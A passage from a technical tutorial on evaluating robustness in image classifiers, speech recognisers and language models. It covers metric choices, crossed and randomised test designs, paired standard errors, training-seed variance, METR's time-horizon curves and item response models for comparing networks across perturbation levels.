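Some of this relationship is automatic, because a model that is nearly always right nearly always gives the same answer. The researchers therefore calculated how consistent a model would be if each of its 24 answers were independently right with a probability equal to its performance. On IMDB, where the models scored 95 to 97%, this would give 33 to 54% consistency, but the models reached 81 to 94%. This means they tend to get the same examples right each time.

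The evidence that accuracy itself produces robustness is weaker. The six datasets differ in more than difficulty. For example, the two easiest allow only two answers, which makes agreement more likely. Models with similar performance can also differ a lot in consistency. On a set of yes/no questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss performed within 1 point of each other, but one was consistent on 78% of examples and the other on 56%.

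A model can be consistent without being right, because one that always fails has a perfectly stable score. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also examined published results from ToRR, a test of reasoning about tables that measures how little a model's score varies across versions of a question. On its financial questions, the weakest of 14 models had a performance of 4% and the highest robustness, 0.63, while the strongest had a performance of 47% and a robustness of 0.59. The researchers therefore separate consistent success from consistent failure in an additional analysis.

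They studied only open-weight models and mild changes that preserve the question's meaning, and note that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

### Clean accuracy that robust networks give up

Under adversarial attack, robustness and clean accuracy often pull apart. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The average gaps, in percentage points, were:

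| Test | Robust networks | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to an ordinary network of similar design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers accuracy than comparing with the best ordinary network, which may be more accurate because it has a different architecture or more training data. The estimate is still approximate. Bunzel matched 184 networks, but for 94 of them he used a related design because no one had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact one. The accuracies also come from published sources that used different training recipes.

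Neither the drop nor the ratio counts low clean accuracy against a network. Suppose two networks both score 48% under attack but have clean accuracies of 80% and 60%. The first has a drop of 32 points and a ratio of 0.6, and the second has a drop of 12 points and a ratio of 0.8. The second network looks better on both measures, although it is no better under attack and 20 points worse without one. Bunzel avoids this problem by keeping clean and robust accuracy as two separate numbers.

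### Scoring only the items a network gets right

Another common correction is to test each network only on the items it classifies correctly when they are clean, and to measure what fraction it still classifies correctly after they are perturbed. Every network then starts at 100% accuracy, but each has its own test set, because different networks get different items right.

This measure is closely related to the ratio. Let k be the share of a network's correct answers that stay correct under perturbation, and g the share of its wrong answers that become correct. Then

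p_s = p₀k + (1 − p₀)g

and dividing by p₀ gives

p_s / p₀ = k + g(1 − p₀) / p₀

The ratio equals k only if g is zero, meaning that wrong answers stay wrong. For worst-case accuracy, g is always zero because the adversary can leave a misclassified image unchanged. With random noise, some wrong answers may become right by chance. If 10% of them do, A's ratio of 0.80 corresponds to a k of 0.79, and B's corresponds to 0.73. The ratio overstates k more for the less accurate network because it has more wrong answers that can become right.

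Even when g is zero, equal ratios can hide a difference between networks. Suppose the test has 100 items, and 58 of them are correct for both A and B when clean:

| Clean result | Items | Still correct for A under noise | Still correct for B under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 58 | 52 | 46 |
| Only A correct | 32 | 20 | 0 |
| Only B correct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 100 | 72 | 48 |

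A keeps 72 of its 90 correct answers and B keeps 48 of its 60, so both have a ratio of 0.8. On the 58 shared items, however, A keeps 90% and B keeps 79%. A's overall ratio is lower than 90% because it includes 32 items that B couldn't recognise even without noise, and A keeps only 63% of those. B never risks losing them. (With so few items, a gap of six could easily be chance in a real test.)

Shared items have their own selection bias. They are the items the weaker network can recognise, so they are mostly easy, and the stronger network can usually tolerate more added difficulty on them before it fails. Suppose 100 items are ordered by difficulty, and A recognises the easiest 90 and B the easiest 60. Noise then makes every item harder by the equivalent of ten places, so A recognises the easiest 80 and B the easiest 50. The noise affects both networks equally, but A still recognises all 60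 shared items and B only 50. A looks immune to the noise because the ten items it loses are all outside the shared set.

The shared set also depends on which networks are in the comparison. Adding a third, weaker network removes more of the difficult items and can change the result for A and B. A tester who uses shared items should therefore also report how many items remain and the results for the full set.

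### Test sets filtered to fool one network

Selecting items that a particular network gets wrong, known as adversarial filtering, produces the opposite bias. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The filtering guarantees a low score for that ResNet-50 and tends to lower the scores of similar networks that make the same mistakes.

In the 100-item example, A gets ten of the clean items wrong. On those ten, A scores 0% and B scores 20%, although B is 30 points less accurate overall. On the 40 clean items that B gets wrong, A scores 80% and B scores 0%. Neither result measures the effect of noise. If a tester used A's mistakes as the strongest level of a robustness curve, A's accuracy would fall to 0% at that level without any perturbation.

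Some of A's mistakes also depend on the random seed used in training, so A would probably get a few of the ten items right if the tester retrained it with a different seed. A filtered set can still be useful for comparing networks that weren't used to filter it, provided none of them is much more similar to the filtering network than the others are.

### Choosing a correction

The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know:

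| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often is the network right under this perturbation? | Perturbed accuracy, or corruption error for an average over several kinds |
| How many extra mistakes does the perturbation cause? | Absolute drop, or relative corruption error for an average over several kinds |
| What share of the network's correct answers survives? | Share of clean-correct items that stay correct, or the ratio if wrong answers stay wrong |
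| Which network loses fewer of the items that both recognise? | Accuracy on shared correct items |
| Does the network gain or lose ground within a particular group? | Change of rank |
| How much clean accuracy did robust training cost? | Gap to an ordinary network of the same design |
| Is the network more accurate than its baseline accuracy predicts? | Effective robustness |

None of these measures corrects for a change of items between levels if the baseline comes from different items. The two networks from earlier scored 95% and 80% on one clean batch, and 85.1% and 54.6% on a harder clean batch. If a tester used these batches as levels 0 and 1, the ratios would be 0.90 and 0.68, even though neither batch has any noise. Using the second network as a reference doesn't help either, because the first would have a relative corruption error of 39% and seem much more robust. If the tester measured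 the baseline on the harder batch instead, both ratios would be 1. ImageNet-C avoids this problem because it uses the same images at every severity.

Scoring only the items that a network classifies correctly without noise requires a clean test of the items at each level, so the baseline comes from the right items. But the remaining items can still differ between levels in how easily noise affects them, as the photographs of large and small objects did in the earlier example.

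Pathak and colleagues found such a difference between datasets. Under strong pixelation, detectors had ratios of about 0.6 on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets, nearly twice their ratios on COCO. Each ratio used a baseline from the same dataset. The researchers attribute the gap to the images' contents. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with about 42% in COCO, and about half of ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% of COCO images. If a tester used COCO images at the weaker levels and ODinW-13 images at the strongest, the ratio could rise at the strongest level even though the pixelation was worse.

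## Using the same items at every level, or assigning them at random

The surest way to deal with composition effects is to prevent them with a crossed design, in which every network answers every item at every level. When the same items can't appear at every level, as in most tests of people, the tester can randomly assign items to levels.

### Running a crossed design

1. Choose the items and prepare them all in the same way. Remove any that can't take the strongest perturbation, so that none drops out later.
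2. Make one version of each item for each level, including an unperturbed version for level 0.
3. Save the perturbed files, or the random seeds that produced them, so that every network gets the same noise.
4. Run every network on every version.
5. Record whether each network answered each version correctly, and not only the accuracy at each level.

If the tester drew new noise for each network at step 3, one network might get easier noise than another. Worst-case perturbations are an exception, because an attack exploits the weaknesses of a particular network. For these, the tester keeps the clean items, the size limits and the attack settings the same for every network. The error calculations later in this section require the record from step 5.

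ImageNet-C uses the same photographs at every level of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each photograph therefore appears in 75 versions, which makes 3.75 million test images. The corruptions vary from image to image where possible (each fogged photograph has its own fog, for example), but anyone can download the corrupted files, so different laboratories can test on identical images. The rules forbid training on any of the 75 corruptions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra types for training or for tuning a method.

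"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" uses one set of corrupted photographs to compare ways of making a ResNet-50 more robust. Evening out the contrast of the images and briefly retraining the network lowered its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 74.5%, while removing noise from the images before classification raised it to 82.1%. Because the photographs were the same each time, differences in their difficulty can't explain either change.

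### Seven training regimes on one set of recordings

The design works equally well for sound. Braun, Neil and Liu (2016), in *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared seven training regimes for a network that transcribes speech. They tested all seven on the same 333 recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, first clean and then at 15 signal-to-noise ratios from 50 down to −20 decibels. At 0 decibels the speech and the noise are equally powerful. They repeated the test with two kinds of noise, pink noise (a steady rushing sound) and babble (many voices at once). Five of the regimes gave these word error rates:

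| Training regime | Clean speech | Pink noise, 0 dB | Babble, 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 13.8% | 86.4% | 102.2% |
| Pink noise, mixed in once | 17.3% | 59.8% | 94.1% |
| New pink noise on every pass through the data | 13.3% | 45.0% | 72.7% |
| The same, plus random noise in the sound features | 13.6% | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| The same, starting with the loudest noise | 15.9% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

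(The rate can exceed 100% because words that the network inserts also count as errors.)

The curves for the last two regimes cross. Starting with the loudest noise gives more errors on clean speech and fewer at 0 decibels. Since the recordings are the same throughout, the crossing can't come from a change of items.

Using the same recordings at every level also rules out an easier batch as the reason the network in the second row made fewer errors with a little pink noise (16.2% at 25 decibels) than with none. If the recordings had differed, a reader would probably have assumed that was the reason. Braun and colleagues point out that 25 decibels was the average noise level in training, and the other noise-trained networks also did best at around 25 to 35 decibels.

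### Why people need a different test

Because people remember images, a tester can't simply show them every version of each one. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, addressed this by showing the most distorted version first. Their participants had to recognise ten breeds of dog under five levels of blur or noise. If someone named the breed correctly at the strongest level, Dodge and Karam counted the weaker levels as correct too. Otherwise they showed the image again later with less distortion.

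This procedure keeps the same images at every level, but measured accuracy can never improve as the distortion gets stronger. Lucky guesses also accumulate, so a person who guessed at random each time would score 10% at the strongest level and, after five chances, 41% at the weakest. Dodge and Karam tested the networks by the same procedure to keep the comparison fair, but a network that gives the same wrong answer every time gains nothing from extra chances.

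### How Geirhos and colleagues assigned their images

The more common solution is to show each person different images at each level. The study by Geirhos and colleagues is a large and careful example, with 82,880 trials in twelve experiments. In each trial, a person saw an image for a fifth of a second, then a burst of noise to interrupt further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories.

For each experiment and each person, the researchers drew 70 to 80 images per category at random from a pool of 213,555. They divided each category's images evenly among the levels. Eight of the twelve experiments had ten images per category at each level. The other four had fewer levels, so each level had 20 to 40 images per category.

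Nobody saw an image twice in the same experiment, with one exception. To test the effect of file compression, three people repeated the contrast test with the same images in lossless files. The 2.68-point improvement mentioned earlier comes from this second test, so memory or practice might account for some of it. But the researchers left about six months between the tests, and the networks, which retain nothing from one test to the next, also did better on average with the lossless files.

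People and networks performed similarly when only the colours changed. People did better under all the other distortions, by a wide margin for noise, blur and rotation.

The networks' error bars come from the seven runs described earlier, the most possible without showing a network any image twice. These runs used the same trained network on different images, so the bars measure how much the results vary with the choice of images, not with training. The researchers could have shown the networks every image at every level, but chose to match the human test.

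They also trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted images. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin. Two other networks, trained on every distortion except one kind of noise, scored only 11 to 14% on that noise, while a network trained on it scored above 70%.

Another group of networks trained on uniform noise and one other distortion. They did better than the networks trained on a single distortion, but they also trained for twice as long. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved when the researchers doubled its training time, so the mixture may explain little of the improvement.

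The test images came from ImageNet's training set, and Geirhos and colleagues probably used them to train their own networks. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) state in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* that the study used the same images for training and testing. The size of the test pool is consistent with this. The 16 categories make up about a fifth of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, or some 256,000, and removing the greyscale, small, very bright and very dark ones leaves roughly the 213,555 in the pool.

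This weakens the claim that specialised networks surpass people, since the networks may have partly memorised the photographs. It doesn't weaken the finding about unfamiliar noise, because familiar photographs should have made that test easier. It is less certain whether the failure is general. A network that Jang and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise performed quite well on salt-and-pepper noise, but it had already been trained on clean images, and its later training mixed clean and noisy ones.

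### What random assignment guarantees

Random assignment gives every item the same chance of being tested at each level, so the composition effect averages zero over many repetitions for every network. Random assignment also averages out differences between items that the tester never thought of, including differences in how badly noise affects them, which a baseline curve can't detect.

A single random assignment can still give some levels easier items than others. Suppose a tester randomly divides 1,000 items into five levels of 200, and a network's baseline accuracy is 90%. The difference in baseline accuracy between two levels then has a standard error of 3 points. Testing more networks on the same assignment won't remove that difference, because they all share it. If each participant gets a new random assignment, as in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the chance differences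 average out.

Balancing the categories helps only a little. The noise-trained network in the earlier example scored 94% on trucks and 70% on cats. For sets of 160 items drawn at random from equal numbers of trucks and cats, the standard error of the network's accuracy is 3.0 points. Including exactly 80 of each in every set lowers it only to 2.9, because most of the variation is among the cats.

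The assignment also has to be truly random. Image collections are often sorted by class or source, so giving the first 200 files to level 0 and the next 200 to level 1 can produce a large composition effect.

### Rotating items through the levels

With several groups of participants, a tester can do better than chance. In a rotation, each set of items appears at a different level for each group. The following example has three sets, with baseline accuracies of 95% (set A), 90% (set B) and 85% (set C). The perturbation costs 5 points at level 1 and 20 points at level 2:

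| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A, 95% | Set B, 85% | Set C, 65% |
| Group 2 | Set C, 85% | Set A, 90% | Set B, 70% |
| Group 3 | Set B, 90% | Set C, 80% | Set A, 75% |
| Average | 90% | 85% | 70% |

Group 1's curve is too steep, and group 2's rises at level 1. The average is exactly right, because each set counts once at each level. A group of unusually able people wouldn't distort the curve's shape, as long as their ability added the same number of points at every level.

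Jang and colleagues showed 800 images to 20 people, rotating the images through ten noise levels with five images per category at each level. Each person saw every image once in pixel noise and once in a cloud-like noise, in separate sessions. Half of the participants began with each noise type, so any help from remembering the images was shared between the two types. The networks didn't need this rotation, so Jang and colleagues tested them on all 800 images at each of 20 levels.

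The noise level is the image's share of the mixture, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the image), and the threshold is the share at which accuracy reaches 50%. A lower threshold means greater robustness. People's thresholds averaged 0.255 in pixel noise and 0.315 in cloud-like noise, while eight standard networks averaged 0.535 and 0.446. On the same photographs, cloud-like noise was therefore harder for people and pixel noise was harder for the networks.

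### Paired errors

Reusing items also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose networks A and B answer the same 1,000 items. Both are right on 840 and both are wrong on 70. Only A is right on another 60, and only B is right on the remaining 30, so A's accuracy is 90% and B's is 87%.

If b items are right only for A and c only for B, out of n, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

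SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 0.94 points. If A and B had answered separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error would have been √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.43 points. Each network would then need about 2,280 items to match the precision of the shared set.

The gain comes from the 910 items on which the networks agree. They add nothing to the difference, whereas with separate sets one network might have received more of the hard ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the general relation for two networks whose scores on the items have correlation ρ:

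SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B

In the example, ρ is 0.56. The paper calls the reduction "free" because it needs no extra testing and the scores of even unrelated models are likely to be correlated.

The same method works for D(s), the difference between two perturbation effects. For each item, the tester takes A's noisy score minus its clean score (each score is 1 or 0), subtracts the same quantity for B, and averages the results. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 items, noise makes both networks fail on 100 items, A alone on another 60, and B alone on another 120. A's accuracy falls from 90% to 74% and B's from 87% to 65%, so D(s) is 6 points in A's favour. Its standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 2.5 if each of the four accuracies were measured on a separate set of 1,000 items.

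Comparing many networks raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the usual 5% threshold found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%.

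He then compared six real language models on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons and three did afterwards, though one of those three narrowly missed significance under another valid method. Comparing every pair of four training regimes at eight noise levels would take 48 comparisons, so a tester should decide in advance which ones matter.

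### Resampling whole items

There is no simple formula for the error of some features of a robustness curve, such as the level at which accuracy halves or the point where two curves cross. A tester can estimate it with the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new test sets:

1. Draw 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, take its results for every network at every level.
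3. Recalculate the curves and the feature of interest.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval.

Mistakes are likely in step 2. Resampling each level separately treats the levels as if they had different items, which usually makes the intervals for slopes too wide. Pooling the results from five levels as 5,000 independent answers makes the interval for the average accuracy over all levels too narrow. If each item's result were the same at every level, that interval would be too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

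The *evalci* library has a function that resamples whole clusters. A tester can use it here by treating all the results for one item as a cluster. If items are related, like frames from one video, the whole video should be the cluster.

### Several training runs for each regime

All these errors describe two particular trained networks. A claim about training regimes also has to account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two networks from the same regime can differ more in robustness than in clean accuracy.

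*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 eight times with the same method. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 68.2 to 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2 to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. More test images would hardly reduce the spread on ImageNet-C, because it already has 50,000 images for each corruption at each severity.

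The paper describes the variation as minimal, and all eight runs beat the control network's 32.9%. But it gives only one figure for the control. If the control varies as much from run to run as the new method does, the average gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 1.1, so the evidence for the gain is much weaker than it appears from the eight wins.

Larger differences have been found in certified robustness, the share of items for which a proof rules out any successful perturbation up to a given size. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points across ten random seeds and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst seeds. For comparison, it cites a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

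*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) offers the explanation that training can arrive at many solutions that do equally well on ordinary images but can differ substantially on corrupted ones. The paper found such differences even in large networks trained on much more data.

If the true accuracy of each regime varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and the tester trains R networks per regime, the error of the difference between the regimes is approximately

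SE = √(2σ²/R + SE_items²)

With σ = 1 point, the 3-point difference between A and B has a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 0.94, so it could easily be due to chance. Five runs per regime would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points. Starting every regime from the same initial weights, as Braun and colleagues did, removes one difference between the regimes but doesn't show how the results would vary with other weights.

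Three runs are only slightly better than one. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared three variants of a network on ImageNet-R, with three seeds each. Two of them differed by only 0.03 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 1.7 points. The interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, instead of the usual 1.96, because three pairs of runs give a poor estimate of the spread. The paper rightly doesn't claim that the variants are equally good.

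### Is it wasteful to reuse items?

One objection to reusing items is that a second test of the same photograph adds little information, so it would be better to test new photographs. If a tester can collect 5,000 answers from each network across five levels, a crossed design covers 1,000 items, while a design with new items at each level covers 5,000.

The two designs are equally precise for accuracy at a single level, since both use 1,000 items there, but the crossed design is more precise for the fall between levels. Network A's fall from 90 to 74% has a standard error of 1.2 points with shared items and 1.7 with separate ones, so a design with separate items would need about 2,100 at each level to match the crossed design's precision.

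The objection is correct for the average accuracy over all five levels. If an item's results at different levels have a correlation of 0.5, the crossed design's error on this average is about 1.7 times as large as it would be with new items at each level. New items also make the test more likely to include rare cases, such as an unusual breed of dog. A tester who only wants to know how often a network will fail in mixed conditions might reasonably prefer new items.

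In most robustness studies, the tester can use the same items at every level. Collecting and labelling photographs is expensive, but adding noise to them and running an image classifier take little computation, so someone with 5,000 labelled photographs can usually test all of them at all five levels. If each answer is expensive, as it may be with a large language model, the tester can repeat only some of the items across levels and use these anchor items to link the levels.

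## Comparing networks when each level needs its own items

Some levels can't share items. Nobody can photograph the same traffic at the same moment in thick fog and in sunshine. If the levels are task lengths, a ten-minute programming task and a ten-hour one have to be different tasks. A curve of accuracy against school grade also uses different questions at each grade, since each question belongs to only one. Languages are a partial exception because questions can be translated, but a translation may be clearer or clumsier than the original.

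### Task length

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives language models tools and a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time a skilled person needs for the task. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve passes 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the model works.

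This isn't strictly a robustness curve, because nothing is perturbed, but each task appears at only one point on the horizontal axis. GPT-5's results also vary greatly among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Its average at that length therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR happened to include.

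Long tasks are scarce. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least 8 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Even if the 31 tasks were independent, a 50% success rate on them would have a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Running each task several times would not reduce the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

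The enlargement also shows what a change of items does to a comparison. METR tested several models on both sets of tasks:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
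| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. The new estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, down from 165. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new testing software. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals are wide. One of the main contributors to the original research wrote that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

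The task lengths on the horizontal axis also contain errors. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded lengths are probably overestimates, because noise is more likely to have raised an extremely high value than lowered it. Capping every length at 8 hours lowers the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. A rougher correction for the noise lowers them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

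*Task-Completion Time Horizons* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the curve, but if the open-ended tasks are also the long ones, a drop at the far end could come from either their length or their open-endedness.

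### Lengthening the same question

A tester can lengthen an input without changing the question by adding irrelevant text around it. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) made several versions of each reasoning question, with padding of different lengths, types and positions. The language models it tested became noticeably less accurate at lengths far below the maximum they could accept.

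Padding measures the effect of having more to read, whereas METR's longer tasks require more work. METR doesn't count a search for a few facts in ten million words as a long task, because many people could divide the text between them. It also doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

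Padding can't turn a short task into a long task of this kind, so the padding result can't explain why models fail at long tasks. They may fail because of the length itself, or because long tasks tend to involve other difficulties. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, an essay that draws on experience at METR, treats this as an open question and suggests five possible explanations.

### Why the curve alone can't separate items from levels

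Suppose a network scores 80% on the items at level 0 and 50% on different items at level 1, a fall of 1.39 logits. The new items may be 1.39 logits harder, in which case the level has no effect, or they may be equally hard, in which case the level explains the whole fall. Any other split between item difficulty and the level fits the scores equally well, including one where the new items are easier and the level lowers performance by more than 1.39 logits.

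In earlier sections, the tester could settle this by removing the noise and measuring a baseline curve. That isn't possible here, because the tester can't remove the length from a ten-hour task and still have a task to run.

An item response model makes the problem precise. Educational testers developed these models to compare students who had answered different questions. The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, resembles the skill-and-difficulty model of Recht and colleagues, but on the logit scale. For a network of ability θ and an item of difficulty b, it is

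P(correct) = expit(θ − b)

A network whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and each extra unit of difficulty lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1. The chance depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so the zero point is arbitrary, and testers often set the average difficulty to zero.

Now let δ be the damage in logits that level s does to a network from regime r. The logit of a correct answer to item i becomes

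θ_r − b_i − δ_(r,s)

If item i appears only at level s, we can estimate only the sum b_i + δ_(r,s) from the data. Adding 0.5 to the difficulty of every item at that level and subtracting 0.5 from the damage to every network leaves every prediction unchanged. This is called an identification problem, and adding more networks or more items of the same kind will not solve it.

A comparison between two networks can survive. On the same item, their logits differ by

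(θ₁ − θ₂) − (δ_(1,s) − δ_(2,s))

and the difficulty has disappeared. The tester can therefore estimate how much more damage the level does to one network than to the other, without knowing how much it does to either. But b must be the same for both networks. If it isn't, as with the trucks and cats earlier, a batch of items that suits one network looks like greater robustness.

To measure the damage to a single network, the tester also needs random assignment of items to levels, anchor items, or a measure of difficulty from outside the experiment. Random assignment is possible only if each item could have appeared at any level, so it can't be used when the levels are task lengths.

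### Adjusting for a known difference in difficulty

Suppose the tester knows from other evidence that the level 1 items are 0.77 logits harder. The network scored 50% on them, a logit of 0. Its logit would have been 0.77, or about 68% accuracy, on items as easy as those at level 0. Of the 30 points lost, 12 are therefore due to the level and 18 to the harder items.

The tester can also make the comparison on the harder items. If the level had no effect, the network's logit on them would be 1.39 − 0.77 = 0.62, an accuracy of 65%, so the level lowers accuracy by 15 points. In both comparisons, the level lowers the logit by 0.62.

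An error in the outside evidence directly affects the result. If the difference in difficulty is 0.77 ± 0.3 logits, the level's effect on the easier items could be from 5.5 to 18.5 points.

This calculation treats all the items in a set as equally difficult. In practice they vary, and two sets with the same average difficulty can give different scores. A network with an ability of 1.39 scores 80% on a set where every item has difficulty 0. If half of the items have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, it scores 97% on the easy half and 35% on the hard half, or 66% overall. With a difficulty for each item, the tester can adjust more accurately:

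1. Estimate the difficulties under the same conditions for all the items, using networks other than the ones in the comparison.
2. At each level, find the ability at which the average of expit(θ − b_i) over that level's items equals the network's measured accuracy.
3. Use that ability to predict the network's accuracy on one reference set, and plot the predictions.

Step 1 prevents a circular argument. If the tester estimated an item's difficulty from answers given at the item's own level, the estimate would already include the damage done by that level, and adjusting for difficulty would remove that damage from the comparison.

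The spread of difficulties also affects the gap between two networks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a test by how its items are distributed along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the gap between two models on a test can differ from the gap on a target mix of difficulties by at most

L × W

where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes along the scale, and W is the average distance by which the items would have to move to match the target. If L is 0.4 and W is 0.1, the gap on the test is off by at most 4 points, so a model that leads by more than that on the target also leads on the test. Across 25 popular tests, 10 had a W of at least 0.1 from an even spread of difficulties.

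They also measure the widest stretch of the scale without items, since a test can't detect an improvement confined to such a stretch. Similarly, if every item at the strongest level is harder than anything in the reference set, step 3 predicts scores on items easier than any the network faced at that level, so the predictions rely entirely on the shape of the model.

METR's curve has nearly the same form as the one-parameter model. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted success rate is

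expit(β(ln h − ln t))

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. Difficulty is thus the logarithm of human time. METR normally fits a separate β for each model, but if all the models share one β, this is exactly the one-parameter model, with ability β ln h and difficulty β ln t. The shared slope gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit, among about ten alternatives that METR tried.

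### Guessing

The one-parameter model lets accuracy fall to zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a better formula is

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 × expit(θ − b)

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, show how much this matters when comparing slopes. They analysed the answers of 1,000 language models to MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated from the wording of each science and mathematics question how much step-by-step reasoning it required, then measured how steeply each model's accuracy fell as the required reasoning increased. Each question has only one reasoning depth, so this curve, too, has different questions at each level.

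Measured in logits, more capable models seemed to decline far more steeply, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But the floor effect described earlier could explain this, since weak models score close to 25% even on easy questions. When Paquin and Jain simulated answers with a guessing floor and no true relation between ability and slope, the correlation was −0.90, stronger than in the real data. Among the more capable half of the models, where guessing matters less, the correlation was −0.40 in the real data and −0.12 in the simulation.

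They then added the guessing floor to the model. A small effect of 0.086 logits remained for each standard deviation of reasoning depth and each unit of ability. The naive comparison had the right sign but greatly overstated the difference.

### Anchor items

Anchor items are useful when some items can exist at two levels. Suppose 200 items appear at both levels in the earlier example, and the network answers 160 of them correctly at level 0 and 136 at level 1. Its accuracy on the anchors falls from 80% to 68%, a drop of 0.63 logits. If the level affects the other items as much as it affects the anchors, the remaining 0.76 logits of the total drop come from harder items.

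The paired formula in the previous section gives the anchors' error. If the network loses 30 of the 200 items and gains 6, its score falls by 12 points, with a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points. Testing thousands of level-specific items would make the 80% and 50% more precise but would not reduce this margin.

No item has to appear at every level. One group of anchors can connect levels 0 and 1, another levels 1 and 2, and so on. But the errors accumulate along the chain. If each connection has an independent standard error of 0.2 logits, the difference between level 0 and level 4 has a standard error of 0.4.

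The anchors must also be typical. A question that translates easily into Tamil may lose less in translation than one that depends on an English idiom, and a street that a photographer can revisit in fog may be simpler than a crowded one. Choosing anchors because they are easy to reuse could therefore make the effect of the level look smaller than it is.

### Is an item equally difficult for every network?

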